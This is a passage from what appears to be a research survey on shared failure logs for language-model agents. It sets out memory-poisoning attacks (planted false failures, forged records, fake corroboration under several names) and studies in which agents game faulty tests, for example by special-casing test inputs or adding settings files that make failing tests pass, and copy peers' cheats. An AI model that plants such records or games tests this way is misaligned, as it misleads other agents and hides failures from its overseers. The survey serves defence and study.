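If someone falsely records that upgrading a library fixed a failing test, the next agent upgrades the library, sees the test fail again and has lost one attempt. If someone instead falsely records that the upgrade did not help, every agent that believes the entry skips the upgrade, and so never runs the test that would refute it. The hot stove effect also keeps options out of use, but there bad luck determines which option is avoided, while here the person who writes the false entry chooses it.

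Agents' habit of double-checking may not help much with reported failures. The agents in *The Troy Moment* typically re-checked a peer's claim before acting on it, but an agent that accepts a report of failure has nothing to act on and moves on to its next idea.

Some false successes last for the same reason. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) forged records of earlier steps checking some incoming data. Agents that retrieved these records then skipped the checks that would have revealed the problem. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of trials against undefended agents.

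### Four kinds of planted failure

Planted failures differ in what is false about them, and so in what would expose them.

| Kind | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| False report | An entry describes a failed upgrade that nobody attempted | Missing or inconsistent test output, or a new test |
| Staged failure | Someone runs the upgrade with the network switched off and posts the real output | A new test under normal conditions |
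| True failure without its conditions | The upgrade failed on an outdated operating system, which the entry leaves out | The full record, or a test on another system |
| One source posing as several | One writer reports the same failure under five names | Evidence of who controls each name |

Requiring test output in the log makes false reports harder to write, but an agent that stages a failure has genuine output to attach. Leaving out the conditions under which a test failed is even harder to punish, because everything in the entry is true and an honest agent could have made the same omission by accident. An agent that poses as several sources can mislead any system that counts reports, such as SearchOS, which strengthens its "do not retry" advice each time a failure recurs. In DeLM, an agent can post a FAIL entry before anyone has repeated the test.

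### When a second test pays

In the library example, the second agent starts with a 0.6 probability that the upgrade works, and a working upgrade still fails 30% of the time. One honest report of failure lowers the probability to 0.31. Suppose instead that one report in five is planted, and planted reports always claim failure. A working upgrade then leads to a report of failure with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.44, while a broken one always does. One report of failure now lowers the probability that the upgrade works to 0.264 / (0.264 + 0.40), or 0.40.

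The upgrade has a 0.40 chance of working, and the agent's own test of a working upgrade succeeds 70% of the time, so a retest has a 0.40 × 0.7 = 0.28 chance of success. An agent that trusts every report would put that chance at 0.22. The retest is worthwhile if it takes less than about 28% of the time a working upgrade would save. For an upgrade that would save an hour, the limit is about 17 minutes, or 13 minutes if the agent trusts every report.

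With a single report, distrust changes few decisions. A one-minute test is worth repeating even if every report is honest. A half-hour test isn't worth repeating even if every report is planted, because the agent's chance of success would only return to the 0.42 it had before reading the log. A longer retest is justified when other agents can use the result. If eight agents would each save an hour and believe a report of success, it is worth spending up to about 2.2 hours on the retest.

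Repeated reports make a bigger difference. The next table gives the probability that the upgrade works given several reports of failure, assuming honest agents' slips are independent.

| Reports of failure | All reports honest | Each report has a one-in-five chance of being planted | One-in-five chance that a single attacker wrote them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
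| 3 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

An agent that assumes five failure reports under different names come from five honest witnesses will conclude that the upgrade almost certainly doesn't work. If a single attacker might have written all five, the upgrade still has nearly a one in four chance of working.

These figures are similar to the earlier ones for correlated errors, but they lead to different advice. Agents that share errors will probably fail again if they retry. A planted report has no effect on the test, so an agent that tries the upgrade after five reports that may all come from one attacker still has about a one in six chance of success.

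### What memory-poisoning studies have tested

*Memory poisoning* means planting false or misleading records in a memory that an agent will consult later. Most of the studies described here plant successes, preferences or instructions, and none measures the effect of planted failures separately. They therefore show how readily agents store and follow bad records in general.

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted false successes in the memory of a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o. The agent stores procedures from successful tasks and looks up similar ones later. An ordinary-looking document led it to store unsafe procedures, such as skipping checks, as if they had worked well before. A small number of these records made up a large share of what the agent retrieved for later, harmless tasks. The agent did not track where its records came from, so it could not tell the planted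 successes from real ones.

*OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to planting failures. It targeted agents that reflect on past cases and write general rules for themselves. Acting as an ordinary user, the attacker gave the agent ten cases, each with a solution that was right for that case but unreliable elsewhere. Each case also described an invented disaster caused by handling it in the usual way. In one example, an agent books a flight without checking the weather, and a hurricane strands the traveller. The target agent then made it a rule to check the forecast before any booking, and checked it even for an indoor business meeting.

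Wang and colleagues also tried leaving out parts of the cases. The table shows how often a GPT-4o agent applied the attacker's rule to later tasks.

| What the planted cases contained | Mathematics | Medicine | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 8.9% | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| Problem and solution | 14.6% | 10.3% | 17.5% |
| Problem, solution and invented disaster | 59.1% | 52.0% | 71.9% |

Most of the effect came from the invented disaster, a made-up failure of the ordinary method. This suggests that vivid reports of harm can change what agents do. In the published examples, though, the agents responded by adding a precaution or favouring the most dangerous diagnosis. The experiment does not show whether an agent would abandon a working option after a plain report that it had failed. The attack was strongest when the agent reflected only on planted cases, and it had little effect when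 most of the batch was ordinary cases.

Using a better model did not protect the agent. GPT-4o-mini applied the attacker's rule to 31% of mathematics problems, about half the rate for GPT-4o. With GPT-5.4 in a different agent system, the attack cut mathematics accuracy from 99% to 29%. Wang and colleagues suggest that models better at reflecting and following instructions also follow bad rules more faithfully.

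In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added three false records to a memory that held 300 genuine ones, to make agents choose a risky tool over a safe one, for example to shut down a server instead of diagnosing its problem. One record resembled a technical fact, one a company policy, and one an incident report in which using the safe tool had led to harm. Across ten models, agents chose the risky tool in 70% to 86% of tasks on one benchmark, 51% to 72% on another and 64% to 85% on a third. These figures include any risky choices that the agents would have made anyway, and they do not show how much the incident report contributed.

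*MemMorph* also tested whether apparent corroboration matters. Agents made the risky choice in 78.6% of tasks when the three planted records were of different kinds, compared with 59.4% when they were of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues think a statistic, an incident and a policy were more convincing together because they seemed to support one another independently. Retrieval explains part of the gap, since agents retrieved at least one planted record in 93.8% of tasks with mixed records and 81.5% with uniform ones. If the attack worked only when agents retrieved a planted record, it succeeded in 84% and 73% of those tasks, so some of the gap remains. Agents made the risky choice less often when the memory held more genuine records, and the rate fell to 43.1% when there were 2,000 of them.

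In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues wrote 700 false memories about users' opinions and circumstances, 139 of which were explicitly meant to discredit a rival by saying that the user had a low opinion of its product or brand. The attacker hid an instruction in a document that the user later shared with the assistant, and never accessed the assistant's memory directly.

Depending on the model, assistants that managed their own memory stored 64% to 99.8% of the false memories in this group. A separate memory manager retrieved 90% to 95% of the false memories it held when the user asked about a related subject, but only 3% to 8% when the subject was unrelated. From start to finish, the attack influenced 41% to 74% of related conversations and at most 1% of unrelated ones. Commercial goals, which include promotion and smears, were among the easiest to plant. A smear resembles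 a planted failure report, but these false memories were claims about what the user believed, not about the result of an attempt.

An attacker may not need false records to mislead agents. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) changed what agents learned from in five ways and measured how often this led them to a wrong decision. It counted only questions that the agents answered correctly both without memory and with normal memory. The table gives the range across six models on multiple-choice questions.

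| What the attacker changed | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Wrote false content straight into the memory | 20% to 91% |
| Replaced most of the supporting records with forgeries | 19% to 79% |
| Used true records from situations that favoured the wrong action | 47% to 71% |
| Kept a misleading selection of true records | 52% to 84% |
| Presented the same true records in a misleading order | 37% to 95% |

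Claude Sonnet 5 was the hardest to mislead on average. Forged records changed its decision in 19% of cases, while a misleading selection of true records changed it in 52%. The comparison is rough because the two rates are based on different questions.

The experiments with true records are relevant to failures that someone reports without their conditions. After learning from a misleading range of situations, Claude Sonnet 5 made the right choice in every situation where the learned action was appropriate, but in only 52% of those where it wasn't. On the questions where Pan and colleagues had tested a misleading selection from the record, it made the right choice 48% of the time with that selection and 94% with the full pool. A log that keeps every attempt, including successes, would therefore make this kind of manipulation harder.

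Cui and Du (2025), in *MAD-Spear*, studied one source posing as several during multi-agent debate, a procedure in which several models answer, read one another's answers and revise. They had a few compromised agents each produce several plausible wrong answers, so the other agents saw more support for an error than existed. This damaged the groups' performance on five benchmarks more than an earlier attack had. The attack spread wrong answers rather than reports of failure, but one writer posting a report under five names would exploit the same weakness.

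### Dishonest members in older theory

Online marketplaces faced a similar problem long before language models. In *Immunizing Online Reputation Reporting Systems Against Unfair Ratings and Discriminatory Behavior* (2000), Dellarocas distinguished ballot stuffing, where buyers collude with a seller to give it unfairly high ratings, from bad-mouthing, where buyers give unfairly low ratings to hurt a seller. A planted failure is a form of bad-mouthing that targets an option instead of a seller.

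One of Dellarocas's remedies is to hide sellers' identities from buyers, so that buyers can't single out a victim. Hiding identities works better against bad-mouthing than against ballot stuffing, because a seller can secretly identify itself to its friends but has no reason to do so to its enemies. The remedy would be hard to apply to a failure log, since an agent has to know which option it tried.

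Michiardi and Molva (2002) took a stricter approach in *CORE*, a design for wireless networks in which devices relay one another's messages. Devices could share good reports about each other but not bad ones, so they couldn't spread false accusations. The same rule would stop planted failures, but it would also eliminate the shared record of failures.

*Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which honest and malicious agents face the same options with unknown payoffs. Each honest agent occasionally asks a peer for a recommendation. Honest peers name the option that looks best to them, while malicious peers can name any option. Under earlier algorithms, a single malicious agent could eliminate the guaranteed benefit of cooperating.

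Their solution is a blocking rule:

1. Each honest agent keeps a small set of options that it always considers. The sets are arranged so that some honest agent has the best option in its own.
2. When a peer recommends an option, the agent adds it to the ones it is trying.
3. If the recommended option does not become the one it uses most, the agent blocks that peer and takes no recommendations from it for a while.
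4. Later blocks last longer. Early ones are short because honest peers also make poor recommendations before they have learned much.

The guarantee concerns *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with always choosing the best option. For an agent working alone, the bound on regret grows in proportion to K log(T) / Δ, where *T* is the number of rounds and Δ is the gap in average payoff between the best option and the next best. With the blocking rule, the bound grows in proportion to (m + K/n) log(T) / Δ, whatever the malicious agents do. With 100 options (*K*), 20 honest agents (*n*) and three malicious ones (*m*), the leading factor falls from 100 to 3 + 100/20 = 8, ignoring constants. Each malicious agent raises an honest agent's bound by about as much as one more option would if the agent worked alone.

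The guarantee requires that every agent can contact every other. In a 2022 follow-up, Vial and colleagues showed that the rule can fail badly when agents are arranged in a line and can contact only their neighbours.

The rule works because agents test what a peer recommends, which exposes a peer that makes bad recommendations. Agents don't run that test when a planted report says an option failed, so the guarantee does not cover a log that makes them drop options on a peer's word. One way to stay closer to the model would be to let reported failures change the order in which agents try options, but keep every option on at least one agent's list.

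Language-model agents also struggle with dishonest peers over longer periods. In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated 150 agents travelling through a simplified New York and 100 adversaries who tried to talk them into passing billboards. The travellers did not know who the adversaries were. Over ten rounds of training, agents running on a small model, Qwen3-4B, consistently rejected more than 90% of the harmful suggestions when they received them. Yet even in the safest round, 70.7% of the travellers visited a billboard location at some point.

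That figure counts every visit, including any that no adversary caused. Still, an agent that rejects 90% of bad suggestions has a 65% chance of following at least one out of ten, if each decision is independent. More travellers reached their destination in another round than in the safest one, so more caution did not always make the agents better at their task.

### What each defence costs

The main objection to this position is that checking every report can take as much work as the reports save. If eight agents each repeat an hour-long dead end to confirm it, the log has saved them no time. Karamchandani and colleagues argue similarly that an agent that always re-validates its memory would lose the efficiency that memory is supposed to provide. A useful check has to take less work than repeating the attempt, or apply to only some of the reports.

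Provenance records need little computing power, but agents can easily lose or fake them. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), an agent's context can mix user messages, retrieved documents, tool outputs and old memories without separating their sources, which lets hostile text influence what the agent stores. Karamchandani and colleagues labelled forged records as the agent's own verified work, and the records passed a simple check of the labels. Labels should therefore come from software that the agent writing the record cannot control.

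Even a reliable provenance label identifies only the writer of a failure report, so the reader must still judge how far to trust that writer. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents can struggle to judge one another's competence and credibility. Labels are more useful for cleanup, because once one planted failure is discovered, a designer can find everything else the same source wrote.

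Reproducible evidence of a failure includes the exact command, software versions, inputs and full output, so that another agent can repeat the attempt. This detail makes false reports harder to invent and helps agents notice missing conditions. The records take up storage and time to read, and some agents can't share their inputs because the data are private. Even with a full record, agents can't detect a staged failure until someone reruns the test under normal conditions.

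A less demanding alternative is to have a program or a language model inspect each entry for signs of manipulation. In the *MemMorph* experiments, a language model that screened new records lowered the attack's success rate from 78.6% to 54.9%, but wrongly rejected 4.3% of genuine records. Wang and colleagues found that an auditor cut the success rate of MemoryGraft, which plants records of supposed successes, from 53% to 5%. It cut the success rate of their own attack only from 59% to 40%, because their cases contained correct solutions and no openly malicious instructions. SENTINEL, a defence built by Karamchandani and colleagues, checks each record for structural signs of forgery in less than a millisecond. It reduced their attack's success rate to as little as 0% and raised no false alarms on 326 genuine records, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1%. They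 did not test it against an attacker who fully understood how it works.

**Independent confirmation** means that agents abandon a route only after separate sources have reported its failure. In the earlier example of eight agents and an hour-long dead end, the group loses about two hours on average if it requires two failures, one hour if it believes the first report, and four hours if it has no log.

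Making sure that the sources are separate is difficult. Karamchandani and colleagues added forged records that cited earlier forged records. This created a false consensus and defeated A-MemGuard, a defence that flags records that differ from the majority. Confirmation should therefore come from agents under different control, preferably running different models.

Confirmation can also come from other cases, or from agents that challenge a lesson before anyone stores it. Wang and colleagues tested both against their attack:

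| Defence | Mathematics | Medicine | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 52.0% | 71.9% |
| Searching for a wider range of cases | 37.4% | 27.4% | 46.5% |
| Debate between independent agents | 28.9% | 21.4% | 30.7% |

Debate cut the attack's success by more than half in every area. But it takes several extra model calls per lesson, and the attacker's rule still affected at least one task in five.

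**Random retests** deal most directly with the problem that agents stop testing an option once they believe it has failed. Suppose each agent that would otherwise skip the upgrade tries it one time in ten. If the upgrade works, each of these agents has a 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% chance of exposing the planted failure, so exposing it takes about 14 agents on average. If the upgrade really is broken, the group makes only a tenth of the attempts it would make without a log. Random retests work against all four kinds of planted failure because they test the option itself and an attacker can't predict which agent will run the test. They are slow when few agents consider an option. With only three agents, there is an 80% chance that none of them exposes the false entry.

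A successful retest also has to change the record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that in most of them, the evidence that would have stopped the failure was available but unused. In a third of the runs, the systems detected a fault but never responded in a way that removed it. The paper lists re-checking beliefs against the environment among the controls that could have helped. In a failure log, a success should therefore automatically reopen every entry it contradicts.

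**Expiry** makes old reports lose weight or disappear after a set time. It would have helped the groups of agents that kept avoiding an option after it had recovered. But it also makes agents regularly retry options that still fail, so reports about things that rarely change, such as a missing feature in an old version of a library, should last longer than reports about a server outage.

A designer can't count on agents to forget a planted record. In Wang and colleagues' tool-use experiment, the attack's success rate was still 72% after 50 ordinary queries. An attacker can also repost a report when it expires, and if each repeat counts as new evidence, expiry gives no protection. An expired entry should therefore regain its weight only when someone supplies a new test result.

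## Do agents take a peer's failure as a warning?

A shared record of failures saves work only if the agents that read it avoid repeating those failures. Recent experiments show that they often don't. In several, agents that saw a peer's rejected or mistaken attempt became more likely to produce something similar. But in another, one sentence saying that a colleague had been fined made many models far more careful.

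### A test that only cheating could pass

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest study of how agents react to a peer's bad example. Its subject is *reward hacking*, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. The study covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six leading models, and Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment before running it.

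Each agent received a programming problem with a set of visible tests. One test expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed it. Agents were not allowed to alter the tests or write code that singled out test inputs. If they could not complete the task as specified, they were to write ABORT and explain why. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed one test, or report the faulty test. Agents could also cheat to pass every test, for instance by writing code that recognised the faulty test's input and returned the wrong value.

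Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then formed teams of four or 16 with a shared record, a file that showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

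Part of that gap may come from the problems themselves, because a team whose problem makes cheating tempting is more likely both to have a cheat in its record and to cheat again. But the effect remained large when Vaid planted the records. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 44% of agents cheated when the record held no accepted cheat and 96% when it held one. The jump was larger for GPT-4.1 (9% to 86%) and somewhat smaller for GPT-5.6 Terra (17% to 58%). Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases with an accepted cheat in view.

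Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On one problem, where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so visible cheating does not always spread.

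### Rejected cheats and honest failures

A cheat that is accepted looks like a success, so these results mainly show that agents copy what appears to work. Vaid also tested what happens when a peer's attempt visibly fails.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheats with the reviewer's labels, and 59 of the 172 agents (34%) cheated. It is hard to say how much of this came from seeing the cheat, because the same model's cheating rate when it saw no cheat ranged from 0% to 44% across experiments, depending largely on the instructions.

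The next table shows what happened when Vaid changed one thing at a time. All figures are for GPT-5.6 Luna, and the rows come from different experiments with different starting rates.

| What Vaid added | Agents that cheated without it | Agents that cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater | 96% | 68% |
| A note admitting that the test was faulty | 95% | 81% |
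| Six honest teammates whose code failed the faulty test | 0% | 14% |
| One warning from an honest agent, with the cheat unlabelled | 76% (61 of 80) | 15% (12 of 80) |
| A second warning | 15% (12 of 80) | 3% (2 of 80) |

The reversed acceptance is the closest match to a failure log. The agents could read that a teammate had been penalized for the approach, and about two thirds of them still used it.

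The row on honest teammates shows a different problem. These agents saw only six honest attempts, all of which had failed, and some took the failures as a warning against honest work. If a log shows only that an approach failed, the next agent can turn to a forbidden approach as easily as to a better one.

Explicit warnings worked much better. In a team chat, an honest agent named the faulty test and repeated the rule. This warning lost most of its effect once the software had accepted the cheat, with 20% of agents cheating when the cheat carried no label and 82% when it was labeled "accepted". An honest agent's note in the record explaining why it had aborted made almost no difference (81 of 84 agents cheated without it and 78 with it), but there too the software had already accepted the cheat. In the 256-agent networks, warnings from the honest agents kept cheating at 12% after three rounds,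 compared with 30% without them.

### Permission or method

Vaid considers two explanations for why cheats spread. Agents may learn from an accepted cheat what the group tolerates (the *permission* explanation), or they may learn how to pass (the *method* explanation). These lead to different remedies, because clearly rejecting a cheat would withdraw the permission but leave the method visible.

There is good evidence that permission makes agents more likely to cheat. Agents copied a cheat less often when Vaid changed only its label from "accepted" to something else. Telling agents that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests also encouraged cheating when there was nothing to copy. Of 68 agents who read this and worked alone, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not told this. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning,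 although such reasoning can leave out the real cause.

Vaid also looked inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, for the pattern of activity that appears when someone tells the model that cheating is allowed. On a scale where 0 is working alone and 1 is being told outright that cheating is allowed, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap, but the model apparently took even an unlabelled cheat as some permission.

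Most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected", so a belief that cheating was allowed cannot fully explain the copying. A rejected attempt still shows how to cheat. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated took the idea from the code it saw but wrote its own version.

The design of the task made that idea unusually valuable. Every correct program failed the faulty test, so the only passing code the agents could see was a cheat. Even a rejected cheat would pass the visible tests again. An agent has no such reason to copy a library upgrade that leaves the bug in place. Vaid's results therefore apply most directly to forbidden shortcuts, and less to ordinary failed attempts.

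### What happens when honest work can pass

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used tasks that agents could solve honestly. They trained small open-weight models until the models learned to trick the grading software, for example by adding a settings file that made failing tests count as passes. They then showed other models several of the resulting submissions before having them write code for a different task. A submission counted as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary grader and failed a stricter one.

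Some models hardly ever copied the trick at first but copied it after their own attempt failed. The table gives the rates for models that saw ten examples of the settings-file trick. The last column covers only tasks on which the model's first submission failed.

| Model | Used the trick in its first submission | Used it after its own first submission failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% |
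| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% |

Claude Opus 4.7's second figure is low partly because the model had already used the trick to pass many of the other tasks. The change in GPT-5.5 suggests that an agent may ignore a peer's dubious method until it needs one. Failure alone does not seem to lead models to use these tricks. In a related experiment, models coded from an honest agent's plan and could revise after each failure. The Claude and Gemini models used a trick on at most 1% of problems. Hu and colleagues could not run GPT-5.5 in that experiment.

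Hu and colleagues' ranking of models differs sharply from Vaid's, where the OpenAI models copied and the one Claude model did not. The two studies tested different models for copying, and Claude Opus 5 copied far less than Claude Opus 4.7, so one model's behavior is a poor predictor of how the same company's next model will behave. Hu and colleagues also point out that a model may copy rarely because it finds the trick hard to understand or carry out. Most of the open-weight models they tested stayed near zero. Difficulty does not explain why Claude Opus 5.5 didn't copy in Vaid's experiments, since it identified the faulty test every time.

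Another of Hu and colleagues' experiments bears on the method explanation. One agent trained to cheat and three honest agents attempted the same task, and a further agent combined their files into a final answer, knowing which submissions had passed. The final answer often contained the cheater's trick when no honest submission had passed, especially with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but almost never did when at least one had.

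Hu and colleagues derive a condition for when a trick spreads through a chain of agents, each learning from the passing submissions of the one before:

R = kθ / u

Here *k* is the number of submissions each agent sees, θ is the chance that an agent uses the trick when exactly one of those submissions contains it, and *u* is the agent's chance of passing when none of them do. If a small share *x* of passing submissions contain the trick, an agent has roughly a *kx* chance of seeing one and a *kxθ* chance of copying it. Dividing by *u* gives the trick's share of the next agent's passing submissions, which is roughly *Rx*, so the trick spreads if *R* is above 1 and dies out if *R* is below 1.

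Suppose agents see five submissions and copy a single trick 15% of the time. If they solve 90% of tasks honestly, *R* is 0.75 / 0.9 = 0.83 and the trick fades. If they solve only 30%, *R* is 2.5 and the trick spreads, even though the agents are no more willing to cheat. The formula assumes that these rates stay fixed and that no agent invents the trick independently. So shared records are most likely to spread bad methods on hard tasks, where agents also have the most to gain from reading about one another's attempts.

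### Mistakes copied despite a label

Cheating involves a rule and a temptation to break it. Ordinary mistakes offer no such reward, yet models also repeat those after seeing them.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, along with wrong draft solutions written by open-weight models. They chose problems that such models solve only some of the time, and told the 11 models to check each draft before writing a new solution. A wrong draft typically lowered the accuracy of open-weight models by 10 to 20 percentage points. The table shows the results on 21 competition mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each.

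| Model | Accuracy with no draft | Accuracy after one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% |

Besides losing time on the checking, the models wrote answers that were closer to the wrong draft when they had read it than when they had not. Cheng and colleagues found this in the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. They drew each answer as a tree of operations and counted how many changes would turn it into the draft.

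Even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong and warned against copying its answer, accuracy still fell substantially on every benchmark shown except one that mainly tests knowledge. When the model itself had concluded that the draft was wrong, Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy and sometimes beat their score without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B still did badly. Wang's rule that agents must explicitly adopt or reject each failure record might therefore help some models much more than others.

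Cheng and colleagues improved GPT-OSS-20B somewhat by training it to start over after finding an error. On ten mathematics problems, its accuracy after seeing a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% when it saw no draft. But it also became worse at using correct drafts.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, looked for the part of a failure record that causes repetition. The study used six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, that call software tools. Most agent software adds a failed call and its error message to the transcript, expecting the model to try something else. Gumaan measured the effect as

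G = log P(failed call before the attempt) − log P(same call after its failure is in the transcript)

where *P* is the probability that the model writes that exact call. *G* is positive if the record makes the model less likely to repeat the call. It was negative for all six models. When they chose among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not reveal whether the call had worked. Most of the effect remained. Having the text of the call in view accounted for 83% of it. Changing the length of the error message made little difference, and neither did instructing agents not to repeat failed calls. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

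Deleting the failed attempt led to the most repetition, making exact repeats 2.6 times as common. Deletion put the model back in the situation where it had made the mistake, so the model made it again. The same could happen when two agents run on the same model and one is never told about the other's failure.

Gumaan made the failed calls for these measurements by altering correct ones, and presented them in the transcript as the model's own attempts, not a peer's. Far larger models may also behave differently, since the larger model in each family repeated itself less. Gumaan warns against extending this trend, because the size at which the effect would disappear ranges from 20 billion to 79 billion parameters depending on which model is left out of the calculation. Cheng and colleagues' results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro also suggest that leading models are less prone to this kind of copying.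 The leading models in Vaid's experiments were probably not copying in this way, since they wrote new code to carry out an idea they found useful.

### When news of a fine worked

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) found a much stronger response to a peer's misfortune. Twelve models each acted as a company's purchasing assistant and recommended a supplier of printer toner. Three suppliers without an environmental certificate charged $2,800 to $3,100, while two certified suppliers charged $5,200 and $5,800 and took longer to deliver. The assistant's instructions mentioned a state regulation on purchases from uncertified suppliers, and one version added that an audit was "unlikely but possible" and that the fine was $2,400.

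In some trials, the employee's request ended with one of three pieces of news about the company's Austin office: it had just been fined $4,800 for using an uncertified supplier, it had used an uncertified supplier and not been audited, or it had used a certified supplier and passed an audit. The table shows how often the models then recommended a certified supplier when the instructions mentioned a small fine.

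| Model | No news | Austin fined | Austin escaped an audit | Austin complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% | 92% | 4% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 80% | 16% | 28% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 38% | 100% | 28% | 62% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 50% | 100% | 6% | 67% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 16% | 24% | 4% | 62% |
| Average of all twelve models | 45% | 80% | 30% | 71% |

Each model's figures come from at most 25 trials and could easily be off by ten points, but the increases for Grok and Gemini are much larger than that. News of an escape had a weaker effect, and Okamoto and colleagues found a statistically significant drop in only two of the twelve models, Nemotron and Grok. GLM hardly responded to the fine but followed the good example much more often, so a warning that works on one model may have little effect on another.

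The message about the fine contained more than news of a peer's failure. It showed that audits really happen, gave the fine as $4,800 instead of the $2,400 in the instructions, and added that the legal department had said to keep it in mind. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Even if an audit were certain, the $2,400 fine would only cancel that saving. With a $4,800 fine, breaking the rule loses money on average once an audit is more likely than not. An agent that simply compares costs should therefore become more careful after reading the message.

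The models saw no evidence that the fine was real beyond an employee's secondhand remark. That is encouraging for designers who want short failure reports to change behaviour, but it would be just as useful to someone planting false reports.

### How surgeons learned from deaths

People can also learn from a colleague's failure. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) followed 71 heart surgeons through more than 6,500 operations over ten years, as they learned a new, less invasive technique. An operation counted as a failure if the patient died. Surgeons improved more after their own successes than after their own failures, but more after colleagues' failures than after colleagues' successes.

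KC and colleagues explain this with *attribution theory*, which concerns how people account for outcomes. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances, such as a very ill patient, so they see little to change. When a colleague fails, they tend to blame what the colleague did, so they look for the mistake and try to avoid it. Surgeons also learned more from their own failures when their colleagues had experienced more failures.

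The study tracked how surgeons improved but not what they thought, so it cannot confirm that explanation. There are also questions about the data in other papers Gino co-wrote. The Many Co-Authors project gathers information on where the data in all her co-authored papers came from, but it publishes her co-authors' answers without checking them.

Vaid ran a rough equivalent with agents, presenting the same accepted cheat as either a teammate's work or the agent's own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied the cheat when it appeared to be a teammate's, compared with 72 of 84 when it appeared to be their own. Agents may therefore also pay more attention to what others do, but here that led them to copy a bad method instead of avoiding it.

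### What makes a failure a warning

A peer's failure seems more likely to deter an agent that can see what to do instead. Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing assistants always had an acceptable alternative, because two certified suppliers were on the list. Vaid's agents saw no honest code that passed, and reporting the faulty test meant giving up on a pass. Hu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since agents mostly dropped the trick when they had honest code that worked. The failure records in Wang's experiments included advice on what to do instead.

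The studies also differ in what the observing agent learns. An agent that reads about a peer's fine learns what happened to the peer but no new technique, because anyone can pick a cheap supplier from a list. A rejected program shows the full technique, but the label "rejected" gives little information about what would happen to the next agent that tried it. No experiment has yet varied these features separately in the same task, so their relative importance is unknown.

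For ordinary mistakes, the results favour entries that describe the failed attempt and its cause without quoting the attempt. This conflicts with the advice to record exact commands and full output so that others can check a suspicious report. A designer could put the description in the log and the full evidence in an attached file, which an agent would open only to check the report or repeat the attempt. DeLM's log allows attachments, though nobody has tested whether this arrangement reduces copying.

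A description may not be enough when the failure is a forbidden shortcut, because the description can give the idea away. An entry such as "rejected for returning the value that the faulty test expects" would show the next agent how to cheat. The chat warnings that worked in Vaid's experiments named the faulty test and the rule. A failure log entry could do the same. It could state that the test is wrong and that agents should report it, without mentioning how anyone got past it.

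## Does debate correct wrong answers or spread them?

A failed attempt in a log usually carries some sign of failure, such as an error message or the word "rejected". In multi-agent debate, where models revise their answers after reading one another's, a peer's wrong answer is stated confidently, often with a supporting argument, and nothing marks it as wrong. Agents have to work out for themselves which peers are wrong. Debate corrects errors if they do this well, but it can spread them if agents just follow the most common answer.

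### How a debate works

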